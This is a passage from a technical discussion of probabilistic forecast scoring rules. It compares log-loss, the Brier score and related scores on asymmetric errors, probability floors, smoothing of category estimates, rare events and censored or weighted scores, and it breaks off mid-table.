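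### Which of two equal errors is worse

An event has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster says 90% and another says 50%, so both are off by 20 percentage points. Compared with a 70% forecast, both have an expected Brier score 0.04 higher, but expected log-loss is 0.154 higher for the 90% forecast and only 0.082 higher for the 50% forecast.

Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proved that this happens whenever two forecasts of a yes/no event miss by the same amount in opposite directions, unless the true probability is 50%. The less confident forecast, which has the higher entropy, gets the better expected log-loss. The reason is the rate at which the gap grows. At a distance t from the true probability p, the gap grows at a rate of

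t/((p + t)(1 − p − t)) for forecasts that are too high

t/((p − t)(1 − p + t)) for forecasts that are too low

When the true probability p is 0.7 and the forecast q is off by t = 0.2, expected log-loss increases with further error at a rate of 2.22 if the forecast is too high (q = 0.9) and 0.80 if it is too low (q = 0.5). The rate is t divided by q(1 − q), and this denominator shrinks towards zero as the forecast nears 0 or 1.

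A less confident forecast can therefore have a better expected log-loss even when it is further from the truth. In this example, forecasts of 50% and about 85.8% have the same expected log-loss. A forecast between 85.8% and 90% is closer to the true probability of 70% than a forecast of 50% is, and has a better expected Brier score but a worse expected log-loss.

The spherical score, which divides the probability of the actual outcome by the square root of the sum of all the squared probabilities, instead penalizes the 50% forecast more. Higher scores are better, and the 50% forecast falls short of the best expected score by 0.054, against 0.033 for the 90% forecast. Machete concludes that choosing a score means choosing which direction of error you would rather tolerate. He recommends log-loss for forecasts of drought in the UK, because water companies that underestimate the risk may let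 supplies run short. If the true risk is 10%, the expected log-loss is 0.021 above the minimum for a forecast of 5% and 0.011 above it for a forecast of 15%. For extreme inflation he recommends the spherical score, because an exaggerated risk could send people rushing to the shops and push prices up. Both scores are strictly proper, so neither encourages forecasters to lie, and the choice matters only when their honest forecasts are wrong.

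Log-loss penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence when both forecasts miss by the same number of percentage points, but not when both miss by the same factor in the odds. If the true probability is 70%, the odds are 7 to 3, so a forecaster who doubles the odds says 82.4% and one who halves them says 53.8%. The expected log-loss is 0.045 above its minimum for the first forecaster and 0.054 above it for the second.

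### Zeros and floors

Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, collected 426,909 forecasts that 23,530 people made on 441 yes/no questions at Good Judgment Open, and found that forecasts of 0% or 100% were "not uncommon". They would have had to adjust these forecasts to use log-loss. They saw many ways of doing so and no good reason to pick one, so they used the Brier score.

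The usual adjustment is to set a floor on the forecast probabilities. A floor of 0.001 keeps every forecast between 0.001 and 0.999, so no loss can exceed −ln 0.001, or 6.9 nats. A floor of 10⁻¹⁵ limits the loss to 34.5 nats. Some software sets the floor at the rounding precision of the stored numbers, so the loss for a wrong forecast of zero is 36.0 nats with 64-bit numbers and 15.9 nats with 32-bit numbers.

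*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) shows that a floored log-loss is still proper. If the true probability is p, the expected log-loss of a forecast q changes with q at the rate (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative below p and positive above it. The best allowed forecast is therefore p itself or, if p is outside the allowed range, the nearest end of the range. With a floor of 0.001, someone who believes an event has a 0.02% chance gets the best expected score by saying so, but she gets the same score by saying 0% or 0.1%, so the score is no longer strictly proper.

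The choice of floor can decide which forecaster scores better. On 99 questions, Dan gives the actual outcome 1.1 times the probability that Eve does, such as 66% against 60%. His log-loss is therefore 0.095 nats lower on each of these questions, or 9.4 nats lower in total. On the hundredth question, Dan gives the actual outcome 0% and Eve gives it 10%.

| Floor | Dan's loss on the last question | Winner over 100 questions | Margin in nats |
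| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | Dan | 7.1 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | Dan | 4.8 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | Eve | 2.1 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 34.5 | Eve | 22.8 |

The ranking changes at a floor of about one in 125,000. A reader told only that Dan "had the better log-loss" could not tell that the result depended on a setting in the scoring program. A scorer should fix the floor before seeing the outcomes and report it with the result. It also helps to report how many losses the floor limited, because if it limited none, any lower floor would have given the same ranking.

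Unlike a floor on probabilities, a cap on the loss gives forecasters a reason to report probabilities they don't believe. FluSight, the influenza forecasting challenge of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, cut off the log score at −10, which is a log-loss of 10. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, note that the score is then no longer proper. Suppose the cap is 6.91, the maximum loss under a floor of 0.001, and a forecaster believes that an event has a 0.1% chance. If she says 0.1%, her expected loss is 0.0079. If she says 0%, it is 0.0069, because her loss is still 6.91 if the event happens but is now zero if it doesn't. A floor removes this advantage by scoring 0% as 0.1%, so her loss is 0.001 when the event doesn't happen.

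The incentive to report zero is weak, though. On a yes/no question with FluSight's cap, a forecaster can expect to gain at most 0.00005 nats by doing so, and only if she believes the event has less than about a 0.012% chance. The gain is larger when she can round many unlikely categories down to zero.

Forecasters can also limit their own losses. *Probabilistic supervised learning* (2018) recommends mixing a forecast with one that gives every outcome equal probability. If the equal-probability forecast gets 1% of the weight on a yes/no question, a forecast of q becomes 0.005 + 0.99q. Its loss can't exceed 5.3 nats and is never more than 0.01 nats higher than that of the original forecast. The forecaster should do the mixing before submitting. If the scorer does it, the score is no longer proper, because someone who believes 2% then does best by reporting 1.5%, which the mixing turns into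 2%.

### When the record is wrong

Scorers sometimes record the wrong outcome, which gives them another reason to use a floor. Paleka and colleagues cite disputed resolutions on Polymarket, a betting site, and an error rate of 1–5% for questions that a search-based system resolved automatically. They work out what this does to log-loss when true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a fraction r of the recorded outcomes are flipped at random. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities has an expected log-loss of ½ + r. If she keeps her forecasts between t and 1 − t, it becomes

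½ + r − t(1 + 2r) − ln(1 − t)

Suppose a share r of outcomes is recorded wrongly, and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecaster who keeps her forecasts between t and 1 − t has the lowest expected log-loss when t = 2r/(1 + 2r). Her loss is then 2r − ln(1 + 2r) lower than that of someone who reports the true probabilities. If 5% of outcomes are wrong, the best limits are 9.1% and 90.9%, and they reduce her log-loss from 0.550 to 0.545.

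Paleka and colleagues conclude that label errors stop log-loss from rewarding the true probability. This is right if the goal is to forecast the event itself, but log-loss is still strictly proper for the recorded outcome. If 5% of outcomes are flipped, an event with probability p is recorded as "yes" with probability 0.05 + 0.9p. A forecaster who reports that number scores 0.543, which is better than with any limits on the forecasts. The same report is also optimal under the Brier score.

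If 1% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, every possible recorded outcome has at least a 1% chance. Setting a floor of 0.01 on forecast probabilities therefore never worsens the expected loss, however sure the forecaster is of the facts.

### Outcomes that have never occurred

Accidental zero probabilities usually come from formulas. The simplest way to estimate the probabilities of K outcomes is to use their frequencies in past data, which gives zero to any outcome that hasn't happened yet. Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, says that raw frequencies tend to understate uncertainty for this reason. This can happen even when no outcome is rare. With ten equally likely outcomes and 20 observations, there is a 79% chance that at least one outcome is missing from the data.

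The oldest remedy is Laplace's. Before seeing any data, treat every possible set of probabilities p₁, p₂, … for the K outcomes as equally plausible. If the probabilities are known, the chance of a particular sequence in which outcome j occurs nⱼ times is the product of the terms pⱼ raised to the power nⱼ. The average of this product over all the possible sets of probabilities is

(K − 1)! × n₁! × n₂! × … / (n + K − 1)!

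where n is the total number of observations. To find the probability that the next outcome is j, take the average for the sequence with one more j at the end and divide it by the average for the sequence so far. Nearly everything cancels, leaving

(nⱼ + 1)/(n + K)

This is the add-one estimate, because it is the raw frequency after adding one imaginary observation of each outcome. Krichevsky and Trofimov proposed adding half an observation in 1981, which gives

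(nⱼ + ½)/(n + K/2)

The same derivation gives this formula if you start by weighting each set of probabilities in proportion to 1/√(p₁p₂…), which favours sets in which some outcomes are very unlikely.

Suppose 20 observations fall into ten categories, with counts of 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The table gives the probability that the next observation falls into a given category and, in brackets, the log-loss if it does.

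| Times seen | Raw frequency | Add-one | Add-half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.250 (1.39) | 0.200 (1.61) | 0.220 (1.51) |
| 2 | 0.100 (2.30) | 0.100 (2.30) | 0.100 (2.30) |
| 1 | 0.050 (3.00) | 0.067 (2.71) | 0.060 (2.81) |
| 0 | 0 (infinite) | 0.033 (3.40) | 0.020 (3.91) |

Add-one and add-half both move every probability towards 0.1, the equal split, but add-one moves them further. Its log-loss is 0.51 nats lower than add-half's if the unseen category occurs, and 0.10 nats higher if the most common category does.

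Van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven (2025), in *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability*, prove that raw frequencies come within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee when every outcome is common enough. Each outcome's probability must be above a threshold that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size. The researchers also point out that nobody can check this condition, because it concerns the true probabilities.

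### The cost of learning K probabilities

Smoothing prevents infinite losses, but estimates from limited data are still wrong, and more categories make them worse. After n cases, each fitted parameter adds about 1/(2n) to the expected log-loss on a new case, as the opening section showed. K probabilities must add up to 1, so only K − 1 need estimating, and together they add about (K − 1)/(2n). According to van der Hoeven and colleagues, this is also the best that any method can guarantee for large n. For add-one smoothing, Mourtada quotes a bound of ln(1 + (K − 1)/(n + 1)) that holds for any n ≥ 2. With ten categories and 20 observations, the bound is 0.36 nats.

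A forecaster who predicts each case and then updates pays this cost every time. Adding up (K − 1)/(2n) over the cases gives a total of about

(K − 1)/2 × ln n

With 1,000 cases, this is 3.5 nats for two categories, 31 for ten and 342 for a hundred. The last figure is about a third of a nat per case, enough to hide most real differences between forecasters. *Applications of Universal Source Coding to Statistical Analysis of Time Series* (2008) reports Krichevsky's proof that the add-half estimate achieves this total to within a constant, and that no method does better for all probabilities.

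*Compression-based methods for nonparametric density estimation* gives an example of how log-loss accumulates. A forecaster who starts with no data uses the add-half estimate to predict the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. She assigns probabilities of ½, ¼, ½, ⅜ and ½ to the outcomes that occur. Their product is 3/256, so her total log-loss is 4.45 nats, whereas predicting 50% every time would have given 3.47. The difference of 0.98 nats comes from not knowing in advance that the two outcomes were about equally likely.

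The 20 observations in ten categories show how long it can take for learning to pay off.

| Method, predicting each observation in turn | Total log-loss |
| --- | --- |
| Best fixed probabilities, chosen afterwards | 40.3 |
| 10% for every category | 46.1 |
| Add-one | 47.3 |
| Add-half | 49.1 |

Add-half loses 8.8 nats more than the best fixed probabilities. This is well within the limit that *Universal Coding on Infinite Alphabets* (2008) gives for any sequence, (K − 1)/2 × ln n + ln K, which is 15.8 nats here. But add-half and add-one both do worse than an equal split, which ignores the data. After another 20 observations in the same proportions, add-one is 1.8 nats better than the equal split and add-half is about even with it.

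Add-one does better than add-half when the categories are all fairly common, as in this example, even though add-half's guaranteed limit on total extra log-loss is half as large. Each guarantee covers that method's worst case, and add-one's worst case is an outcome that nearly always happens. If the same one of two outcomes occurs 1,000 times in a row, add-one has a total log-loss of 6.9 and add-half has 4.0.

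Bounds on the average loss also give little information about unlucky samples. Mourtada proves that the best amount to add to each count depends on how sure you want to be of a small gap. For a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, it is the larger of 1 and ln(1/δ)/K, where K is the number of outcomes. With two outcomes and a 99.9% guarantee, that is about 3.5 imaginary observations of each.

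The estimates matter most when there are more possible outcomes than observations. For example, with 1,000 possible outcomes and 500 observations, perhaps only 50 outcomes ever occur, each with a 2% chance, or perhaps all 1,000 are equally likely.

| Amount added to each count | Expected gap if only 50 outcomes occur | Expected gap if all 1,000 are equally likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.09 |
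| 0.05 | 0.14 | 1.13 |

In the first situation, add-one gives about 63% of its probability to outcomes that never happen. Mourtada instead bases the amount to add on the data, adding less when the observations keep falling in the same few categories. An analyst can also choose the amount that best predicts some held-out data, as long as those cases are excluded from the final score.

When the possible outcomes are not known in advance, there is no K to put in the formula. *Tracking Changing Probabilities via Dynamic Learners* reserves a probability of at least 0.01 for anything not seen before, so the log-loss on a new item is at most about 4.6 nats.

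### Merging categories

An easier way to avoid zeros is to use fewer categories. Merging the four categories that occurred once with the one that never occurred into "other" leaves six categories. "Other" has a count of 4, so add-one smoothing gives it a probability of 5/26, or 0.19. If the unseen category comes up, the log-loss is 1.65 instead of 3.40.

Most of this improvement comes from asking an easier question. For any grouping,

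log-loss on the full list = log-loss on the groups + log-loss within the group that occurred

If the forecaster splits the probability of "other" equally among its five members, the second part is ln 5, or 1.61, and the total is 3.26. So 0.14 nats of the reduction from merging came from a better estimate, and the other 1.61 came from leaving out part of the question. A merged list always scores at least as well as the full one, so the two scores shouldn't be compared.

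Merging outcomes can also change which forecaster scores better. Suppose forecaster A gives three outcomes probabilities of (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) and forecaster B gives them (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). If the first outcome occurs, A has the lower log-loss, at 0.92 against 1.20. If the scorer merges the first two outcomes, B has the lower log-loss, at 0.51 against 0.69. Both scores are correct, but a scorer who chooses the groups after seeing the outcomes can pick a grouping that favors one forecaster. If the scorer fixes the groups beforehand, log-loss is strictly proper for the group probabilities.

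Until the 2018/19 season, FluSight used a "multibin" log score, which gave forecasters credit for the probability they put on the actual category and on its neighbours within a set distance, so the group of categories counted moved with the outcome. This was meant to reward forecasts that were close enough for practical purposes. Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, warns that this score isn't proper and may encourage dishonest forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes that the next flu figure will fall in one of three neighbouring categories, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the score counts one category on either side of the actual one. If she reports her beliefs, she gets credit for 0.7 when an outer category occurs and for 1 when the middle one does, so her expected loss is 0.21. If she puts 100% on the middle category, she gets credit for 1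 whichever of the three occurs, so her expected loss is zero.

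## Rare events

A forecaster who says 0.1% when the true chance is 1% is off by only 0.9 percentage points, but by a factor of ten. The Brier score depends on the difference in percentage points, while log-loss depends more on the ratio. The two scores therefore differ most on rare events.

### Relative and absolute error

If an event has true probability p, the expected log-loss of a forecast q changes with q at a rate of (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). When q is close to p, the denominator is nearly p(1 − p), so the rate grows in proportion to the distance between q and p. Adding up the rate from p to q gives the area of a triangle with base q − p and height (q − p)/(p(1 − p)):

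log-loss gap ≈ (p − q)²/(2p(1 − p))

Forecasting q when the true probability is p adds exactly (p − q)² to the expected Brier score, so an error of one percentage point adds 0.0001 whatever p is. The same error adds 0.0002 to the expected log-loss if p is 50%, but about 0.001 if p is 5%.

If the forecast misses by a fixed proportion r, so that q = p(1 + r), the log-loss gap for a rare event is about pr²/2 and the Brier gap is p²r². Both gaps shrink as the event gets rarer, but so does the expected score of a forecaster who states the true probability, which is about p(1 + ln(1/p)) for log-loss and about p for the Brier score. As a share of that score, the log-loss gap falls slowly, while the Brier gap falls roughly in proportion to p. The table shows this for a forecaster who always gives half the true probability.

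| True probability | Forecast | Log-loss gap, as a share of the best possible score | Brier gap, as a share of the best possible score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 25% | 21% | 25% |
| 10% | 5% | 6.4% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.25% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 2.4% | 0.025% |

### Jewson's example

Jewson bases his case against the Brier score on errors of this kind. His main example, which Hoessly also uses, is a 10% event with forecasts of 0 and 1/4. The zero forecast has the better expected Brier score, by 1/80. Jewson calls that forecast "a disaster" because the event it rules out happens one time in ten, whereas the forecast of 1/4 at least gives a lowish probability to something unlikely. He thinks that people compare probabilities by their ratio. The zero forecast also has the better expected Brier score when the true probability is 1/1000 and the other forecast is 1/400.

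Jewson acknowledges that this is an appeal to intuition, not a proof. One way to test it is to ask who would lose by relying on each forecast. A user with the zero forecast never acts, and a user with the 25% forecast acts if her threshold is below 25%. The table gives the average loss per case from acting wrongly, as a share of the loss that acting can avoid.

| User's threshold | Right choice at a true risk of 10% | Loss with the 0% forecast | Loss with the 25% forecast |
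| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | act | 0.08 | 0 |
| 20% | don't act | 0 | 0.10 |
| 40% | don't act | 0 | 0 |

A council that grits its roads at a 20% risk of ice is better off with the zero forecast, which Jewson calls a disaster, and a user with a threshold above 25% does equally well with either forecast. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and more of them lie between 10% and 25% than below 10%, so the zero forecast scores better. Log-loss gives so much weight to thresholds near zero that the zero forecast has an infinite expected loss.

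The example therefore shows only that the Brier score gives less weight than Jewson would to people who act on small risks, not that the score is wrong. He limits his claim to users who can't describe their decisions in advance, and for them the choice of score is a guess about thresholds. Smith and Ziehmann (2004), in *On contrasting measures of skill for probability forecasts*, raise the same difficulty for rare events, because many users put one forecast to several uses and have no single set of costs. Jewson's instinct seems sound for disasters, where a precaution often costs far less than the damage it prevents. It is weaker for ordinary decisions about a 10% risk.

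A forecaster who knows the true probability gets the best expected Brier score by stating it, so the score can "over-encourage" forecasts of zero, as he warns, only when someone must choose between forecasts that are both wrong. He is also wrong that the likelihood is higher for the 25% forecast in every sample. Until the first event happens, the zero forecast has the higher likelihood, and therefore the better log-loss, because it gave each outcome a probability of 1 and the 25% forecast gave it 0.75. Ten cases with a 10% risk produce no event 35% of the time, and a thousand cases with a risk of 1/1000 produce none 37% of the time.

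### One per cent or a tenth of one per cent

The same thing can happen with forecasts that avoid zero. Suppose an event has a 1% chance in each of many independent cases. Forecaster A always says 1%, which is right, and forecaster B always says 0.1%.

| | Log-loss | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's expected score | 0.0560 | 0.0099 |
| B's gap | 0.0141 | 0.000081 |
| B's gap as a share of A's score | 25% | 0.8% |
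| Change in the total in A's favour from each event | 2.303 | 0.0179 |
| Change in the total in B's favour from each non-event | 0.00905 | 0.000099 |
| A leads if events exceed | 0.39% of cases | 0.55% of cases |

The approximate formula is inaccurate for an error as large as B's. It gives a log-loss gap of 0.0041, less than a third of the true value. The exact gap, calculated from the two changes in the table, is 0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.00905 = 0.0141.

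Suppose forecast A gives a rare event a 1% probability and forecast B gives it 0.1%. One event cancels B's lead from about 254 non-events under log-loss, or 181 under the Brier score. The event rate at which the two forecasts score equally is always halfway between them under the Brier score, at 0.55% in this case. It is lower under log-loss, so A needs fewer events to take the lead.

In 100 cases, the chance that no event happens is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. If none happens, B has the better score under either rule. Her lead in total log-loss is 0.9 nats, which means she gave the observed outcomes about 2.5 times the probability that A did. A single event in the 100 cases would instead put A ahead by 1.4 nats. With more cases, A becomes more likely to have the better score, and this happens faster under log-loss.

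| Number of cases | Chance that B has the better log-loss | Chance that B has the better Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 300 | 20% | 20% |
| 500 | 4% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 7% |

For rare events, the strength of the evidence log-loss provides about a forecaster depends on how many events the cases contain. When a forecaster understates a rare event's probability p tenfold, her expected log-loss rises by about 1.4p per case, or 1.4 nats per expected event. Two or three expected events therefore provide about the same evidence of the error whether the event's probability is 1% or one in a million, but at one in a million it takes ten thousand times as many cases to expect that many events.

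Log-loss is harsher than the Brier score on only some errors in rare-event forecasts. A third forecaster who says 1.9% has the same Brier gap as B, because both are 0.9 percentage points from the true probability, but her log-loss gap is only 0.0026. One who says 10%, overstating the risk tenfold, has a log-loss gap of 0.071, five times B's, and a Brier gap a hundred times B's. Exaggerated risks therefore dominate Brier scores for rare events, while understated risks barely affect them.

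### Comparing with the base rate

Log-loss is small for rare events because most cases are easy to predict, so the useful comparison is with a base-rate forecast. A's expected log-loss of 0.056 and B's of 0.070 are both far below the 0.693 from forecasting 50% every time, even though neither forecaster knows anything about which cases are dangerous.

Miloshevich, Cozian and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks*, do this with a normalised log score:

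normalised log score = 1 − log-loss/H(f)

where H(f) is the entropy of the base rate f. Higher is better. The base-rate forecast scores 0 and a forecaster who is certain and always right scores 1. On this scale A has an expected score of 0 and B has −0.25.

Researchers trained a neural network on 8,000 simulated years of climate to forecast two-week heatwaves in France, which by definition begin on 5% of summer days. Always forecasting 5% gives a log-loss of 0.199, so a log-loss of 0.15 would be only a modest improvement. The normalised score is the fraction by which a forecast reduces that 0.199. For heatwaves starting the same day, the network scored 0.18 using only soil moisture, 0.26 using only a map of the large-scale air flow, and about 0.45 using both, which corresponds to a log-loss of 0.11. For forecasts more than about four days ahead, the air-flow map was less useful than soil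 moisture, because air flow changes faster than soil moisture.

Nobody knows how close 0.45 is to the best possible score. A score of 1 would be possible only if the input data completely determined the weather. The score depended heavily on how many heatwaves the network had learned from. Cutting the training data from 7,200 years to 100 nearly halved the score, even though 100 summers contain about 385 days on which a heatwave begins.

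Comparing log-loss with the entropy of the base rate changes the assessment of one model in *Forecasting rare exceedance events* (Baggio and Muzy, 2026). Baggio and Muzy forecast strong wind and heavy rain at weather stations in south-eastern France, up to six hours ahead. They trained one neural network to predict only whether each measurement would exceed a threshold. They trained another, with the same inputs and nearly the same design, to predict the whole distribution of wind speed or rainfall, and used that distribution to calculate the chance of exceeding the threshold. The table gives the log-loss six hours ahead and the entropy of each base rate.

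| Event and its base rate | Base-rate forecast | Yes/no model | Whole-distribution model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong wind, 5% | 0.199 | 0.129 | 0.111 |
| Very strong wind, 0.5% | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| Heavy rain, 4% | 0.168 | 0.104 | 0.093 |
| Very heavy rain, 0.4% | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.019 |

On very heavy rain, the yes/no model does worse than a forecast of 0.4% for every hour, with a normalised score of −0.19, although the third column makes it look best on rare events. On ordinary heavy rain, its log-loss is more than three times as high, but its normalised score is 0.38. The base-rate figures are approximate because the rain frequencies are averages over 268 stations. The Brier score supports the same conclusion, since the model's skill relative to the base rate is also negative for the rarest rain.

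Baggio and Muzy explain the pattern with a simplified model in which the quantity follows a bell curve whose centre is partly predictable. As the event gets rarer, the extra log-loss from fitting the yes/no model to limited data stays about the same, while the log-loss of the base-rate forecast used as a benchmark shrinks. The whole-distribution model's extra log-loss also shrinks, because that model is fitted to every measurement, including those on calm or dry days. Its advantage depends on choosing a suitable family of distributions.

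### Giving events extra weight

Some researchers worry that the many quiet cases hide poor forecasts of rare events. *Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of a data centre whose power demand is normal 95% of the time and surges in the other 5%. A model that forecasts normal demand very accurately can get a good average score despite failing badly on every surge. Scoring only the surges, or giving them more weight, would make the score improper.

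If the scorer counts only the cases in which a yes/no event happened, the loss is −ln q for each of them and nothing for the rest. The best report is then 100% every time. If she instead multiplies the loss on each event by a weight w, a forecaster who believes the probability is p has an expected loss of

−wp ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

This is the ordinary expected log-loss with wp in place of p, so dividing by wp + 1 − p turns the two coefficients back into probabilities. The best report is

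q = wp/(wp + 1 − p)

Suppose an event has a 1% chance and the scorer counts each event 99 times, so that events and non-events have equal weight overall. The forecast that minimizes expected weighted loss is then 0.99/(0.99 + 0.99), or 50%. Always forecasting 50% gives an expected weighted loss of 1.37, against 4.57 for the correct forecast of 1%. Under ordinary log-loss, the expected losses are 0.693 for the 50% forecast and 0.056 for the 1% forecast.

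Weighting can still be useful for training a model, as long as the forecaster corrects the probabilities afterwards. Miloshevich and colleagues discarded nine in ten of the days without a heatwave to save time and memory, which has the same effect as giving heatwaves a weight of ten. A network trained on such data outputs about 34% when the true chance is 5%. They converted the output p′ back with the formula p′/(w + (1 − w)p′), where w is the weight, and scored the result on data that kept every day.

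A scorer could also make weighting proper by replacing each forecast q with wq/(wq + 1 − q) before applying the weighted log-loss. An honest forecast again gets the best expected score, because the conversion already makes the exaggeration that the weighted log-loss would otherwise reward. This score gives users' thresholds near zero up to w times the weight that log-loss gives them, and leaves the weight on thresholds near 100% unchanged. It therefore emphasises people who act on small risks, and this emphasis is set before anyone knows the outcome.

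### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, argue that the public judges forecasters much like a scorer who counts only the events. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the failure to warn the public, though the country's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy, and skilled forecasters look incompetent.

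Their simulation shows how strong the effect can be. Each observation is the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part, and the observations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part, the unconditional forecaster always gives the overall distribution, and the extremist shifts the perfect forecast up by 2.5. For a continuous quantity like this, log-loss is minus the logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the observed value.

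| Forecaster | Mean log-loss, all cases | Mean log-loss, largest 5% of observations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist forecaster scores best on the extreme cases, even though it scores far worse than the others overall. But when Lerch and colleagues made enough of the outcome predictable, the perfect forecaster scored best on the extreme cases as well as overall. The dilemma is therefore most serious in fields such as earthquake forecasting and macroeconomics, where even good forecasters know little in advance.

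The same distortion appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. For growth one quarter ahead, a model whose parameters change over time had a mean log-loss of 0.833, against 1.044 for a simpler one with fixed parameters. The simpler model seemed better on the quarters with the lowest growth, about a tenth of the total, at 1.626 against 2.016. All four models even seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than one quarter ahead when judged only on quarters of high inflation.

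Risk managers in finance care most about large losses. *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails* (Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk, 2008) compares a bell curve with a fat-tailed curve of the same variance. The fat-tailed curve has the higher density everywhere below about −2.5. If a scorer counts only returns below that point, the fat-tailed forecast gets the better log score on each of them, even if the bell curve is exactly right. In that case the fat-tailed forecast predicts too many large losses, but the scorer has discarded the returns above that point, which would show this.

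Sorting cases by forecast instead of outcome, as a calibration check does, causes no such trouble, because a good forecaster passes that check.

### Censored and threshold-weighted scores

Diks and colleagues proposed two proper scoring rules that focus on one region of outcomes. One of them, the censored score, keeps the forecast's detail inside the region and merges everything outside it into a single outcome. Suppose a forecaster assigns 60% to a dry day, 35% to light rain, 4% to heavy rain and 1% to extreme rain, and only heavy or extreme rain matters. If the day is dry or has light rain, her censored loss is −ln 0.95, or 0.05, however she divided the 95% between them. If it has heavy rain, her loss is −ln 0.04, or 3.22.

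The loss on the day of heavy rain has two parts. She gave heavy or extreme rain a combined 5%, which contributes −ln 0.05, or 3.00, and gave heavy rain 80% of that, which adds another 0.22. The other proposal, the conditional score, keeps only the 0.22. It is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who predicted heavy or extreme rain every day, in the same proportions, would get the same score. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) describes the general remedy, which is to add a proper score for the probability of the region. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) builds a score for extremes this way, combining log-loss on whether the quantity exceeds a threshold with a separate score for the size of the excess. Diks and colleagues found that the censored score did better than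 the conditional one in every case they considered.

In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the censored score for values above 1.64 restores the correct ranking, with 0.164 for the perfect forecaster, 0.204 for the unconditional one and 2.205 for the extremist. For a yes-or-no event, there are no separate outcomes outside the event to merge, so the censored score is ordinary log-loss.

Censoring also handles events that haven't happened yet. Medical researchers, for example, often know only that a patient was still alive when a study ended. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) keeps the forecast's probabilities for dates up to the end of the study and merges all later dates into one outcome. Dropping the unresolved cases would be simpler, but it would make the score improper. In an example from *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*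 (2026), the event has happened by the cut-off in about 21% of 10,000 cases. If the scorer uses only those cases, forecasters do best by reporting as if the event were certain to happen before the cut-off.

A scorer can turn a forecast of a quantity such as rainfall into many yes/no forecasts of whether the rainfall will be at most z, one for each cut-off z. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores of these forecasts. The threshold-weighted version gives more weight to the cut-offs that matter, such as those above 50 mm. It stays proper because the weights depend on the cut-off, not on the outcome. The same construction works with log-loss in place of the Brier score. For US growth, the model with changing parameters again did better on the threshold-weighted score, at 0.052 against 0.062.

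These scores are proper, but using them does not necessarily make it easier to tell which forecaster is better. Lerch and colleagues found that, on the whole, tests using them detected the better forecast no more reliably than tests using ordinary scores. They explain this with a 1933 theorem by Neyman and Pearson. When one of two fixed forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test for identifying it uses the ratio of the probabilities the two forecasts gave to all the data. The logarithm of that ratio is the difference in total log-loss. Ignoring some of the data cannot make this test more powerful.

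To make the test more favourable to the weighted scores, they then compared two forecasts that differed only above zero, using 100 cases at a time. Neither forecast was exactly right. When the true distribution had a heavy tail and the threshold was very high, the weighted scores favoured the wrong forecast. If no observation exceeds the threshold, the censored score depends only on the probability a forecast gave to values above it, and the forecast that gave them less probability scores better. For the same reason, B scores better than A when 100 cases pass without an event.

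*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) reports a theorem that, for any proper score, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. Log-loss has this weakness because, as McCutcheon pointed out, understating a tiny probability adds very little to the expected log-loss.

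## How often the rules rank forecasters differently

Log-loss and the Brier score can rank two forecasters differently, as in the made-up example of Ann and Cara. Several researchers have studied how often this happens by scoring the same real forecasts under different rules. Their results range from near-perfect agreement between the rankings to almost none, depending largely on the questions and on how extreme the forecasts were.

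### Single questions

On a single yes/no question, log-loss, the Brier score and the spherical score all rank forecasters in the same order, because each improves as the forecast gives more probability to what happened. Their rankings can differ when scores are averaged over several questions, because the rules differ in how much worse they score one miss than another.

With three or more outcomes, the scores can disagree even about a single question, because the Brier score isn't local. Bickel used a simulation to estimate how much this affects rankings. He drew each forecaster's log score at random, between the score for an equal split and the score for certainty. He then drew a quadratic score (the Brier score on another scale) from the range possible given that log score. He repeated this 500 times for each group size and compared the two rankings by their rank correlation, which is 1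 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives his averages for groups of 200.

| Possible outcomes | Rank correlation, quadratic and log | A tenth of forecasters fall by at least | A tenth rise by at least |
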